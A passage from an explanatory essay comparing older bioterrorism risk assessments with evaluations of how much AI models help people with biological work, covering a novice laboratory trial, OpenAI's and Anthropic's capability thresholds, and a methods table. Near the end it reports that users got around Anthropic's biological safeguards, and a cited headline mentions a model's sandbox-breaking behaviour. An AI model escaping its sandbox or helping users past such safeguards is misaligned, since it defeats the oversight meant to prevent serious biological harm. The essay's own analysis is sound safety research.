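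The researchers' main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). So few finished that the comparison can barely distinguish a helpful tool from a useless one. The researchers had planned the trial assuming rates of about 40 and 19 percent. At the rates they saw, they had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

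They also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. The estimated success rate on a typical task with AI was 1.42 times the internet-only rate, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have made a novice about a quarter less likely to succeed or more than two and a half times as likely. This analysis was not planned in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

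The researchers estimated a gain of 1.32 for the whole sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the gain along the steps, as an analyst would with an event tree, would give about 2.9 for three tasks at 1.42 each. One likely reason for the difference is that the models helped more with some tasks than others. In growing cells, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded against 55 percent of the others, and the AI group finished about six days earlier. In assembling DNA, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, and the AI group did slightly worse at finishing.

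### Do knowledge tests measure the right thing?

The trial is good evidence for the sceptics' view. Language models beat specialists on some written biology tests, yet they did not clearly help novices finish the work. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because experts write those tests in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model or other resource, perhaps because people learn manual skills by watching. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

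The trial gives less support to the idea that manual skill is what stops people. Specialists had expected novices to struggle with growing cells because the skill usually passes from teacher to student, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Assembling DNA stopped far more of them, and the models failed there partly because they got facts wrong. Better models can avoid such errors, and Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology already make fewer of them.

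A knowledge test can also be useful without measuring laboratory ability. A model that can't answer basic questions is unlikely to teach anyone much, so a poor score is reassuring. A high score is a reason to run a more realistic test. Those tests are slow. The novices began work in June 2025 and the results appeared the following February, by which time the companies had released newer models. No public trial on this scale seems to have tested the models of 2026.

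The objection is also weaker for experts, who already have the laboratory skills. They may lack knowledge from a neighbouring field, and a written test comes closer to measuring that. The trial also does not settle how novices would fare outside it. The organisers made the work easier than it would be for a real group by supplying the laboratory and materials, but harder by forbidding outside help and stopping after eight weeks.

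### The companies' thresholds

The large developers translate such evidence into capability levels that require extra safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help novices, people with only basic relevant training, to create known threats. The next level, "Critical", mainly concerns helping experts to create dangerous new ones. OpenAI first treated a model as High in July 2025, and did the same with GPT-5 a month later, as a precaution and without definite evidence that novices could create such threats with the model's help. The Congressional Research Service reports that OpenAI published a further governance framework in May 2026, which covers biological risks, cyber attacks, manipulation and loss of control.

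Anthropic similarly separates capabilities related to making known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) from those related to making new ones (CB-2). In its 2025 rules, the lower threshold concerned people with a basic technical background, and the higher one state programmes with expert teams.

These levels resemble "requirements of actors" in the 2018 framework. The 2018 committee asked what sort of people could carry out an attack, whereas the companies choose a sort of person and ask how much the model adds to what that person can do. A model at the lower level reduces the expertise needed for something already possible, and one at the higher level extends what the best-equipped people can do. The companies treat new weapons as the more serious case, although the 2018 committee graded "creating new pathogens" low, because the committee was grading what was feasible at the time and the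 companies are preparing for that to change.

The trial is relevant to the novice level. Participants could use Claude Opus 4 throughout and GPT-5 for the last two weeks. Anthropic had released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's novice threshold. The novices did not do clearly better with these models, but the trial could not exclude a doubling of success, so it does not show that the precaution was unnecessary.

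In its June 2026 system card, the document that accompanies a new model, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it fell short of CB-2. It called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July Anthropic placed Opus 5 at the same level. In August it changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, a revision listed in its *Risk Report* (2026). Comparisons between the June judgment and those made under the new threshold need to account for this change.

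In its latest judgement, in November, Anthropic again placed Mythos 5.2 below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the evidence from experts who worked with the model on two research scenarios, one of them about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the experts' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Anthropic's previous release, Opus 5.5. In each scenario, at least 13 of the 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at telling new ideas from slight variations on old ones.

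thezvi agreed with the decision but objected that Anthropic had not said what score would have changed it. This is a fair complaint. The 2025 academy committee had also left others to set its thresholds, and OpenAI had said in 2024 that it did not know where to put them. Without a number fixed beforehand, each modest rise can look too small to matter.

The two figures that sound most impressive, 15 days and 16 hours, also have no control group. Graders estimated the 15 days, and the 16 hours is what participants believed. Such beliefs proved unreliable in the novice trial. Between the second and eighth weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it had.

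### The methods side by side

The table sets each method beside an older assessment and an AI evaluation that used it.

| Method | Older assessment | AI evaluation | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting an attack into stages | Homeland Security's event tree, 2006 | OpenAI's five tasks, 2024 | Resemblance |
| Asking what the actor needs | "Requirements of actors" in the 2018 ranking | Novice and expert levels at OpenAI and Anthropic | Resemblance |
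| Comparing with a baseline | Gryphon's comparison of modified with unmodified viruses, 2016 | Internet-only groups at RAND and OpenAI | Documented for the contractor; resemblance for the method |
| Expert elicitation | Experts' probabilities in the 2006 event tree | RAND's eight judges, 2024 | Documented to RAND's 1969 paper; resemblance to 2006 |
| Tiers of concern | CDC's categories A to C; the five levels of 2018 | OpenAI's "High"; Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 | Resemblance |

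The baseline is the method most likely to have been brought to language model evaluations by people who had used it in the older assessments. In 2016 Gryphon counted published information as a remaining risk only if nobody had already published a way to get the same result. Comparing a chatbot with the internet applies the same test to a different source. Neither RAND nor OpenAI credited the earlier study for the method, however, and they hardly needed a precedent, since control groups are an ordinary part of experiments.

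The first row does not show that OpenAI followed the logic of an event tree within each task but not across tasks. Its graders gave no credit for later steps if a participant had missed an essential early one, but it did not multiply across the five tasks. Doing so would not have made sense, because the tasks concerned different agents. OpenAI's scores show where a model helps, but not the chance that anyone would get from the first stage to the last.

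### What is new, and what dropped out

The older assessors could not run experiments on the question they were asked, because they could not give a new technology to half of a group of terrorists and compare the results. Testers of language models can do something close to this with volunteers, and they can keep graders from knowing which tool each volunteer had.

Experiments can also test experts' predictions. Before the laboratory trial, specialists and practised forecasters predicted that 12 percent of the internet-only group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the three central tasks. The results were 6.6 and 5.2 percent. Chance could explain the error for the internet-only group, but not the roughly fivefold error for the AI group. In 2006, Homeland Security's experts made many similar estimates about steps that no one could observe, and nobody ever found out how far off they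 were.

Companies can also repeat a test whenever they release a model. By the end of 2023 Gryphon was helping several developers to build tests they could run continually. Anthropic published judgements on new models in June, July and November 2026, whereas Homeland Security had planned one assessment every two years and nobody seems to have redone the 2018 ranking. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), three outside organisations, the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, tested the latest model before its release. But the companies choose the thresholds for their own products and keep the questions secret for fear of helping an attacker. Readers therefore can't check the details much more easily than they could with the classified model of 2006.

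The tests measure one part of the old risk formula, the attacker's capability, and leave out intent. But the effect of a given uplift depends on how many people try. Suppose that an untrained person's chance of success is one in a thousand, and that a model raises it to 1.4 in a thousand. If ten people in the world try during a decade, the expected number of successes rises from 0.01 to 0.014. If ten thousand try, it rises from 10 to 14.

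The companies set their thresholds for weapons that they assume would be catastrophic, and the experiments do not estimate how many people would be hurt. The Office of Technology Assessment did the reverse in 1993, calculating the deaths and assuming that the attackers were capable.

Companies now cover mitigation in documents separate from their model evaluations. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* sets out plans for faster medical countermeasures, earlier warning, better diagnosis and more access to its models for trusted defenders. In the 2018 framework, such defences would have lowered the grade for a capability, but a company's level describes only the model, so it stays the same however ready a country's hospitals are. The companies do limit who can use a model. Anthropic sells the same system in two versions. The widely available one, Fable, blocks most biology research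 tasks, and organisations can apply for the less restricted one, Mythos, through a verification programme.

Developers can see what people ask their models to do, which gives them a source of evidence about intent that no earlier assessor had. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that some users had got around its biological safeguards. Anthropic described them as working scientists and did not claim that they meant harm.
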